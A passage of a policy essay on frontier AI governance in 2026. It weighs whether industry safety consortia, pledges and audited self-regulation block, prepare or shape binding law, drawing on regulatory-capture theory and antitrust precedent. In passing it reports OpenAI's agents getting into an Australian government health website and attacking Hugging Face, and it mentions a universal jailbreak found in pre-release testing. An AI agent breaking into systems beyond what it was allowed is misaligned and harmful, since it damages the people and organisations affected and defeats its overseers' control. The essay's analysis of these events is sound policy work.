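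On the right, former White House strategist Steve Bannon spoke at the same September event as Sanders and said the companies wanted to turn a crisis into "a moat, a cartel", according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. He and Gomez fear that rules will come and favour the largest companies, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that no rules will come. Bannon also wanted Trump to act by executive order rather than leave the matter to Congress. Opposition to self-regulation is therefore wider than support for any particular law, and a coalition that agrees only in opposing self-regulation may have trouble producing a law.

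### Was a law within reach?

The argument assumes that a law would have passed, or at least come close, if developers had not offered an alternative. In the United States that is doubtful. Reporters at Semafor wrote in June 2026 that Congress struggled to pass even uncontroversial legislation and that they could not imagine an AI deal coming together. By 21 July the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, with an election in between (Duball, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that would handle much of any AI law, regards even guidance documents on testing as "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The president had promised never to stifle the technology.

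These obstacles would have hindered legislation with or without a consortium. Much of the industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but disagreement among Republicans also defeated that attempt in 2025, so Congress was failing to pass bills on both sides of the question. If no law was coming, the accord that critics object to displaced nothing, and outside auditors without legal force are still somewhat better than none.

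Defenders of the argument can reply that the chances of passing a law change over time, and that a voluntary body blocks reform by delaying it. Public attention fades after an accident, so a body that occupies it for a year or two can delay action until the chance to pass a law is gone, even if a law looked unlikely on any given day. Timing matters now because Democrats, after the November elections, will take over Congress in January 2027 and say they intend to set safeguards. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal regulation than a year earlier and saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. But a strict federal law still has to get past Trump, and lawmakers have not agreed on what it should contain.

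The reply is stronger outside Washington. Hashim and colleagues report that in November California unveiled proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. An emergency shutdown takes a decision away from the developer, so at least one form of structural reform was on the agenda in the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic. Australia was moving toward binding law at the same time. These cases show that binding law on frontier AI was a realistic prospect somewhere in 2026, which the objection denies. They also count against the argument that accommodation blocks reform, because both governments went ahead even though the same developers belonged to the Forum, had signed the accord, and were planning the Authority.

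Crenson's comparison of two cities suggests that economic dependence may explain the difference. Australia hosts none of the leading developers, and it made its announcement on the day it published a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Washington depends on the industry much as Gary depended on its mill. The Associated Press writes that Trump views AI as vital to competition with other countries and as an engine of the stock market. Such dependence can keep a reform off the agenda with or without a safety consortium, an idea Lindblom took up in his later work on the power of business. California doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also depends on the industry but has proposed some of the strictest measures.

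The reply also risks making the theory impossible to disprove, since it could treat the absence of a law as proof that developers blocked it and the passage of a law as proof that they diluted it. The new Congress offers a fairer test. The theory predicts that wavering members will cite the accord or the Standards Authority as their reason for not voting on approval before release, and that later drafts of the FRONTIER Act will drop its power to intervene but keep its audit duties. If that power reaches a vote and fails because members say they fear losing to China, or passes while the Authority is operating, something else explains the outcome.

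## The case that industry bodies prepare the way for law

Some of the people who design joint safety bodies say that they want a statute, and that somebody has to do the preparatory work while Congress fails to pass one. Others think that outside auditors and a private standards board would govern AI better than any federal agency could. Both groups defend much the same institutions but disagree about what those institutions should lead to. If no law ever followed, the arrangement would have failed by the first group's standards, but the second might call it a success.

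### A step towards a statute

Demis Hassabis wants an industry-funded testing body to start with voluntary reviews and move to compulsory ones, using methods that keep up with the models. His July essay called for "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" testing (quoted in Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026).

Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives the state more to do from the start. He wants developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can catch up. His plan has three steps:

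1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access". They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
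3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed at once to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The steps need not come in order, so industry standards can run alongside legislation when it lags. But Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to set the pace because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The passage is quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative.

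In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing in general. Anthropic had already begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily, in steps it "hope[s] to formalize over time". One step was a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

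The most detailed institutional design is in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), by Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student. Thomas proposes that Congress create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds, which could be based on computing power, revenue or research spending, to join a single self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, which Thomas calls a "proto-SRO", as that organisation. In his view, the Forum lacks only statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and members' fees would cover all costs.

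Thomas gives the example of a new model that scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. Its developer must then run further tests before release and, if the results are inadequate, fix the problem or withhold the model. If the developer releases it anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. The agency could also have the power to sue if the Forum did nothing. This would be binding regulation, and it would also be structural reform because a developer could no longer overrule the Forum on release.

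The agency's final say over rules and penalties partly addresses Theodore Lowi's complaint about private groups exercising public power. But the organisation might have only a dozen members, all influential, and Thomas concedes that this concentrates power. He wants strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. He also argues that every form of regulation risks capture, and that companies already lobby out of public view. Those points are fair, but they show only that his scheme might be no worse than the alternatives.

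### Why a law might need such a body first

Inspectors can't measure compliance with a statute that says only that a model must be safe. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that California had just registered inspectors and asks what they are supposed to inspect against. Somebody has to decide how long a team should try to extract help with a biological weapon before it gives up, and how much help beyond what a search engine provides is too much. Developers have the models and much of the expertise needed to answer, but they aren't the only ones. Britain's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request), and published the result. A shared industry body can save its members from developing incompatible tests, but a state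 that pays for the work can develop tests too.

The tests will also go out of date. A law calibrated for one generation of models may fit the next one badly, and Congress is unlikely to amend it every year. Thomas points to how the stockbrokers' regulator, FINRA, changes its rules. A minor change takes effect on publication, followed by 60 days in which the public can comment and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reverse it. A full rewrite needs approval first and often takes a few months. An AI body could update its benchmarks through the faster process. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, similarly argues that a statute should set the goal of adequately reducing catastrophic risk and let competing licensed assessors improve their methods without going back to Congress. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of a statute, but a weaker reason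 to hand them to industry, since an ordinary agency can also revise its rules without a new law.

Membership can change what a company wants from legislators. If a developer already spends $50 million a year on testing and a competitor spends nothing, a legal mandate would cost the developer almost nothing extra and make the competitor pay too. Before the developer began testing, the same mandate would have cost it $50 million a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions fit this account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei said the right place to start was a law requiring every frontier company to follow transparency practices, which Anthropic had already adopted. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the promise on embedded evaluators. Within days the company was backing the FRONTIER Act, which would make such evaluators compulsory, according to a Politico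 report that Rubio-Licht cites. A company might also back a mandate because it would hurt smaller competitors, and its public support would look much the same.

Antitrust law gives developers another reason to seek legislation. Competitors who agree to slow down may be restricting output, which the Sherman Act forbids. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements, and suggests that Congress may need to create a safe harbour. Altman, however, said OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Both views can be right, because publishing a common test is probably much less legally risky than agreeing on when to release a product. The closer a joint body gets to controlling the pace of development, the more its members need legal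 protection from Congress, even if they oppose regulation.

Finally, a law that requires audits from next year is useless if nobody can carry them out. Voluntary contracts are already creating some capacity. Gadinis writes that METR spent a month in the spring of 2026 working with unreleased models at four laboratories at once. The American Conservative says Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, developers are funding the growth of an auditing profession faster than most bills could, but that profession depends on the companies it evaluates.

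Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the comparison leaves out the serious government penalties without which those supervisors would have no effect. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs a duty to fix whatever the testers find. Someone who sees the evaluators as a step towards law can accept both points, since the law is supposed to add the penalties. The objections are harder to answer for anyone who wants audits without a law to follow.

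### How the safety framework became a legal duty

The published safety framework is the best example of a voluntary practice that became law. METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models by how dangerous they were and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

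Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and the main American developers, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments kept the core of the early policies. Each company would set thresholds for severe risk, explain its safeguards, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments added a promise to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They left out the early policies' specific danger levels and safeguards, since each company was to write its own. Several signatories missed the deadline and faced no consequences.

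The European Union's version, the Code of Practice, appeared in July 2025. It describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still satisfy the Act. The Code kept the rule that a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and added four dangers that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The Code weakened public disclosure by requiring companies to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

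California made nearly the opposite choice in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish their frameworks, with limited redactions, and follow them. The law added whistleblower protection, a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a duty to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It dropped the promise to hold back dangerous models. Developers must explain how they use thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, but the law does not require them to withhold a model that crosses one.

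| Stage | Who sets the threshold | When a model must wait | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | The company | When safeguards fall short of the company's own standard | Mostly the company's choice | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, with outside input where appropriate | When safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Each company explains what role outsiders play | None |
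| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Each company, for risks that include the four named | When the company finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; reports to the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Each company | Only if the company's own framework says so | Each company describes how it uses outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation |

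Legislators took the form of these laws from company practice, and industry can still influence what compliance with SB 53 looks like. The law requires a developer's framework to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which can include guidance from a body like the Frontier Model Forum. A nonprofit and a single company started the process, not the Forum, and governments then encouraged it. Britain, for example, asked developers to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit. This history shows that voluntary practice can supply the content of a law, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a consortium is needed or whether the pledges won any votes.

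Gadinis goes further, arguing that the AI Act copied "almost intact" the regime that companies had built. This is hard to accept for the Act as a whole, though it fits the Code of Practice better. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before any of these frameworks existed. The Act's structure also owes a lot to European product-safety law, and it bans some uses of AI outright.

### Audited self-regulation instead of an agency

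Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues against an AI agency because he concludes that any AI regulator would work for the White House. He starts from Trump v. Slaughter, in which the Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* explains that the reasoning extends to other agencies that exercise executive power, though the Court exempted the Federal Reserve in a separate decision the same day. Gadinis applies his argument to Bernie Sanders's plan for a cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's plan for an office that could block releases, and the Treasury's plan for a FINRA-like body that reports to a Treasury official.

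Gadinis thinks companies already have most of what a regulator would build. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies can't supply independent proof that they followed their own procedures, so Gadinis would have an independent board write a standard and auditors check each laboratory against it.

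His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's bodies founded a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, a club. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time and left their firms, and in 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

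This is a good precedent for a private body becoming more independent, but a rather weak argument against agencies, because an agency forced the change. American accounting standards also matter to companies largely because securities law requires listed firms to use them. If the president controls the SEC, he has some influence over this system too, though he would have to exert it through more people. Gadinis's scheme is closer to supervised self-regulation than his title suggests.

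Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute relies instead on the FTC's power to treat a company's specific public promise as deceptive if the company breaks it. The White House accord could then have legal consequences without a new statute or government-licensed auditors. Londoño has doubts, however, about how long voluntary rules will last.

The method works best on precise promises. If a company said it would hire an outside auditor by December and did not, its statement was false, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to develop AI safely. A company can also avoid the problem by changing its promise in advance or by promising nothing. The amounts companies pay vary widely. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders against a media company and two marketing firms over a supposed AI service that listened to conversations through smart devices. They agreed to pay about $930,000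 in total, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, but only after it had violated an earlier FTC order.

Londoño's enforcer is the FTC, which lost its independence in Slaughter. If Gadinis is right that nobody should trust a regulator whom the president can dismiss, nobody should trust the FTC. A president who had praised the accord might also not want its signatories punished. State attorneys general are a partial alternative. The Wiley newsletter reports that in September a Texas court ruled partly for the state in a case over a social media company's claims that it removed or filtered certain content. Texas could seek penalties at the coming trial. States can therefore enforce public promises without the federal government, provided that federal law leaves them free to act.

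Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* for separating the measurement of a model's dangers from decisions about how to respond. Accredited private testers would measure the dangers under standards set by Congress or by rulemaking, and report to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials would make the decisions and keep every coercive power. A tester that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. But somebody has to judge that independence, and the Center's leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. An administration that disliked a finding could threaten the tester's accreditation instead of interfering with the test.

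The Korea Times opinion article *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026) starts from the same ruling and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It says AI needs a non-partisan expert agency, and it treats Slaughter, which makes such an agency nearly impossible, as a loss for the industry. It argues that companies can plan around a rule they dislike, but not around rules that change with each president. It also cites a Pew finding that about 67 per cent of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Gadinis could use that figure too, though distrust of government does not show that people would trust an auditor paid by the developer.

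### Whether the floor rises

Turning existing practice into law is easy because it requires little change from companies that already follow it. That is also the main worry, because legislators who copy what the leading developers do may fix the law at a level those developers chose for themselves. This has largely happened with the thresholds, which the company sets at every stage in the table.

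Supporters reply that a legislature can raise a legal minimum, whereas a company can withdraw a pledge whenever it likes. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its guarantee not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. In a statement that Thomas quotes, the company said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas takes this as proof that only a rule for everyone will last.

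SB 53 was already in force by then, but it did not prevent the change. It lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic therefore had to explain the change, which a bare pledge would not have required. But a statute protects only the parts of a pledge that legislators include in it. California had never enacted the promise to hold a model back, the most important part for structural reform, so Anthropic remained free to withdraw it.

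There is better evidence that the demands grow over time. Amodei began 2026 by asking for transparency. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was asking for binding rules and a power to block releases, and his outline in November went further. California's proposals that month included emergency shutdowns, little more than a year after SB 53. Industry bodies deserve little of the credit for this. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI and to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Without the attack, the disclosure laws might have satisfied legislators for longer.

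Whether a legal minimum can rise also depends on federal preemption. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state law. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate, so even a law that matched it would disappoint him. OpenAI's June plan would stop states from adding their own duties, so only Congress could raise the minimum.

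## The case that law comes, but on the leading developers' terms

People who hold the third position think that binding law on frontier AI will arrive, and in some places already has. But they expect the companies in the joint bodies to decide much of what it contains, such as which tests count and which developers must take them.

Critics who hold this view can accept most of the history that supporters of industry bodies tell. Published safety frameworks did pass from company policy into statute. The two sides disagree about whether the public got the law it needed or the law the companies found convenient, and scholars have argued for seventy years about how to tell the difference.

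### Four accounts of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave an early version of the idea in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which described a life cycle of agencies. A crisis leads, often after decades, to a statute. The new agency's staff are zealous but inexperienced, and the industry fights them in court. Then the public loses interest, while the staff still deal with the companies every day and come to value good relations with them. Eventually the agency mostly protects the industry from change. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would skip the early, zealous stage, since the companies would found it and probably pay for it.

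The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation usually serves the industry from the start. Companies lack the state's power to coerce, and they want to use it to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought they tend to win because each company has a lot at stake and each consumer very little, an imbalance that Olson had described six years earlier. He tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. After allowing for road quality, he found higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, and lower ones where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks.

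Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars had begun to see capture wherever an industry gained from a rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they set a stricter standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and did enough to cause it. They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should. The usual complaint about California's SB 53, that each company sets its own danger threshold, is at most a charge of weak capture, which calls for amending the law rather than repealing it.

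By this standard, the complaint is unproven. The law draws on company frameworks and resembles them, but a critic would still need evidence that legislators had been ready to set the threshold themselves and that companies talked them out of it.

James Kwak's chapter in the same book describes a kind of capture that can happen without a bargain. Kwak, a law professor, wanted to explain why American financial regulators were so lenient before 2008. He argued that officials adopt an industry's outlook when they identify with its people, know them socially or look up to them. His account is hard to reconcile with the demand for proof of intent, because an official who admires a chief executive may do what the executive wants without anyone having planned it.

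*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That is too broad to be much use as an accusation, since it would also cover a successful campaign by a children's charity. The article's account of why AI is exposed to capture is more helpful. The technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

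### Weak law, no law and burdensome law

Suppose the public interest is to stop AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon, at a reasonable cost. Companies could persuade Congress to pass nothing and rely on the White House accord. They could accept a law that requires a safety framework but lets each company decide how much danger is too much. Or they could back a law that requires every developer, even one that makes only translation software, to hold an expensive licence. All three outcomes would depart from that aim in ways that suit some companies, and could count as capture if the industry's efforts produced them.

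Most of the public argument about AI has used only the licensing version, in which large companies ask for strict rules to keep small ones out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, found that experts mostly feared weak regulation or none instead. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven.

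This is why a critic has to define the public interest before arguing that a law reflects capture. SB 53, for example, exempts smaller developers from some of its duties. Someone who cares most about innovation will see the exemption as protection for start-ups, and would call its removal capture by the largest developers. Someone who cares most about biological weapons will see a loophole for any small company with a dangerous model, and might suspect that investors in start-ups lobbied for it. A critic who chooses the goal after seeing the law can find capture with or without the exemption.

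The accusation of capture is also a lobbying tool. The LessWrong essay *reverse regulatory capture* uses its title to describe companies that allege capture to defeat a rule they dislike. Wei and colleagues suspected some of the companies and investors who made the charge in 2023 of doing this. The charge may still have been true, but a warning about capture from someone who would have to obey the rule isn't independent evidence.

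*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers would not be the only ones trying to influence a central AI regulator. Lawyers, universities, media companies and health-care providers would too, because AI threatens their incomes. The essay adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, though they have exploited existing rules. It favours private governance, but its list of rival lobbies is a fair objection to the claim that developers would write the law unopposed. However, those groups mostly care about how people use AI in their own fields. Few have an obvious stake in how an AI developer tests its models for biological risk, so developers may face little opposition on such questions.

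### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, used the name "bootleggers and Baptists" for the alliances that often produce regulation. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the same laws because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists supplied a public argument that a politician could repeat, the bootleggers supplied money and persistence, and the two groups didn't need to meet.

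Such alliances often influence the form of a rule more than its aim. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, it could have limited how much sulphur a new power plant released and let the owner choose how to comply. Many owners would have bought low-sulphur coal from the western states. Instead, the rules that followed in effect required every new coal plant to install scrubbers, machines that clean the exhaust, even if it burned the cleaner coal. Environmental groups supported this requirement because they wanted cleaner air, as did eastern mines that produced dirtier coal and wanted to keep their customers.

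In AI, one person can play both roles. Dario Amodei may sincerely believe that unregulated AI could kill people, and Anthropic may also profit if its competitors have to test as much as it does. The American Conservative grants that his intentions may be benevolent but argues that his proposals would create a cartel anyway. We therefore learn little about whether a rule is good from its backers' motives. It is more useful to ask whether the rule's design helps incumbents in ways its stated purpose doesn't require.

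Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how a company can gain from a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its rivals more, some will raise their prices or leave the market, and the company can win their customers. Fixed costs have this effect on smaller rivals because they don't shrink with the size of the business.

Suppose complying with an AI law costs $20 million a year, whatever the developer's size. A giant has revenue of $40 billion, a challenger $600 million and a small developer $50 million. The challenger's model is powerful enough to count as frontier. The table gives the cost as a share of each developer's revenue.

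| Developer | If the law covers everyone | If it covers revenue above $500 million | If it covers models above a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant, $40 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Challenger, $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small developer, $50 million | 40% | Exempt | Exempt, or 40% if its model crosses the threshold |

A law without a threshold would probably put the small developer out of business. A revenue threshold like California's spares the small developer but leaves the challenger at the greatest disadvantage, since its burden as a share of revenue is about 67 times the giant's. A capability threshold, which Demis Hassabis proposed, exempts most small companies but covers the rare one that builds a dangerous model cheaply. A safety law should cover that company, and an incumbent worried about cheap competitors would also want it covered. The FRONTIER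 Act divides developers into tiers, which could make the increase in burden at the threshold less abrupt.

On the same numbers, compliance costs alone seem a poor reason for a giant to want a law. If the small developer closed and all its customers moved to the giant, the giant would gain $50 million in sales. At a 50 per cent profit margin, it would earn $25 million from them, only $5 million more than its compliance bill of $20 million. That is too little for a company with revenue of $40 billion to campaign in Congress for. The challenger would dislike a cost of 3.3 per cent but would survive it. One economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

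Much higher compliance costs could change this, and so could a rule that some rivals can't meet however much they spend. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture comes to $200 million a year, which would be a third of the challenger's revenue, though a smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators. The shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act is an example of the second kind of burden, because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't switch off the copies. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term commercial threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, so a law's treatment of open models is a better sign than its compliance costs of whether companies support it for commercial gain. Such a rule also has serious safety reasons behind it, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public.

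### What interviews and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews, one of them with a small group, in January and February 2024, before any state had passed a law like SB 53. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and researchers at think tanks in the United States and Europe, but nobody who worked at a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what regulation was for and what the industry wanted, then showed each person a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately.

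Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. One interviewee said that companies' announcements of their own safety policies "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another, a former congressional staff member, said companies like to argue over technical details, where they have all the statistics and their critics seem to lose every exchange.

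Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and one of them was doubtful because developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business, a reason that is less convincing now. The prediction about agenda-setting has proved more accurate, since SB 53 made company-written frameworks a legal requirement the next year.

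The study's interviewees were not a random sample, and people who see a list of mechanisms are more likely to name the ones on it. The figure of 15 out of 17 measures how many informed people thought agenda-setting was important, not how much it changed the law. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing". One is standard-setting in consortia, where companies agree on practices without involving other stakeholders. Seven experts drew up the list from earlier research and their weekly discussions of the news over more than ten months, then revised it after trying it on 100 articles.

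Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, sampled from an initial search that returned more than 24,000 results. Two people coded each article and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded 249 instances and found at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 per cent of articles, and complaints about red tape in 15 per cent.

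The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. A wire service reports announcements and most lobbying is private, so the difference can't mean that lobbying was rarer in the events Reuters covered. The coders also often disagreed. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

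A more basic problem is that the list counts tactics rather than their effects. A company can ignore copyright law or exaggerate what a product can do, both of which are on the list, without changing any regulation. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not show whether the tactics affected what regulators did. The study offers little evidence about consortia, because none of the ten most common mechanisms belonged to the category that includes joint standard-setting. This could mean that consortia matter less than critics think, or that committee work on standards rarely makes the news.

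Both studies are good guides to where to look. Measuring an effect on law requires comparing what companies asked for with how the text changed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in 2006 for more than 30 federal rules, using almost 1,700 public comments. They found that agencies moved the final rules towards what business commenters wanted but made no similar move for other commenters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at public comments on AI as a way evidence reaches regulators. Such records exist only where an agency publicly asks for comments, and the three developers' edits to the White House's testing framework last summer are still secret.

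### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the largest American developers, made the best-known accusation against the joint safety effort. In September 2026 he said that those developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, CNA reported. He also said at an investment summit in Toronto that Amodei's request for the US government to loosen antitrust law for safety work should raise red flags. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) adds that he accepted that the risks were real and wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. Gomez has commercial reasons for making the accusation, but his preferred solution would give the whole industry less power, including Cohere.

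The developers answer that competition is part of the danger. Altman told a conference that he thought it was great for the industry to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". He said people become very scared when they suspect that some companies might not do the right thing. Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Cartels do not usually ask the government to supervise them, though Stigler would have replied that the best-protected cartels start that way.

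Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel could form, because Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one and technology executives are intensely competitive. Economic theory partly supports this, since companies that agree to hold back production lose money if outsiders fill the gap, and Meta and the Chinese developers are outsiders. The argument is strong against a joint slowdown but weaker against a joint standard, because if customers and governments came to expect the Standards Authority's approval, its members would gain even though Meta stayed away.

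Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already used the safety consortium for a partly commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a developer queries someone else's model on a large scale and trains a cheaper one on the answers. The practice breaks the companies' terms of service, and it may produce powerful models without safeguards, so the Forum has a reason to be concerned. It also helps lower-priced competitors, which gives the members a commercial motive (the bootlegger's) alongside the safety one (the Baptist's).

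#### Joint testing and joint slowdowns

Developers run little antitrust risk when they publish a common test, because each still decides what to build and when to sell it. The risk grows if they exchange results for unreleased models, since each then learns how advanced its rivals are and roughly when they will launch. A shared threshold for release increases the risk further because, as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts it, a company that helps set the threshold has some influence over whether a competitor's model can pass.

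The Supreme Court addressed this danger in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association wrote a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. When it considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring, makers of steel pipes recruited new members to vote against the change at the annual meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law lets companies do together. The Court held that this protection did not cover their actions inside a private association. An AI standards body could face a similar antitrust claim if its founders wrote tests that only their own kind of model could pass.

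An agreement to slow down is the most exposed to antitrust challenge, and safety may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred professional engineers from competing on price. The engineers said low-priced work would endanger the public, but the Court held that a profession could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The developers' case for slowing down sounds much like the engineers', though no court has yet decided whether it would also fail.

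Government supervision can allow agreements between competitors that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, which helps explain the appeal of a body modelled on FINRA. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix the commissions brokers charged because Congress had put the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in charge of supervising those rates. The SEC had already ended the practice by then, but supervised self-regulation in the American stock market had included open price-fixing for most of its history. Any legal protection for cooperation on safety would need to be narrow to avoid permitting something similar.

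#### What the US authorities have said

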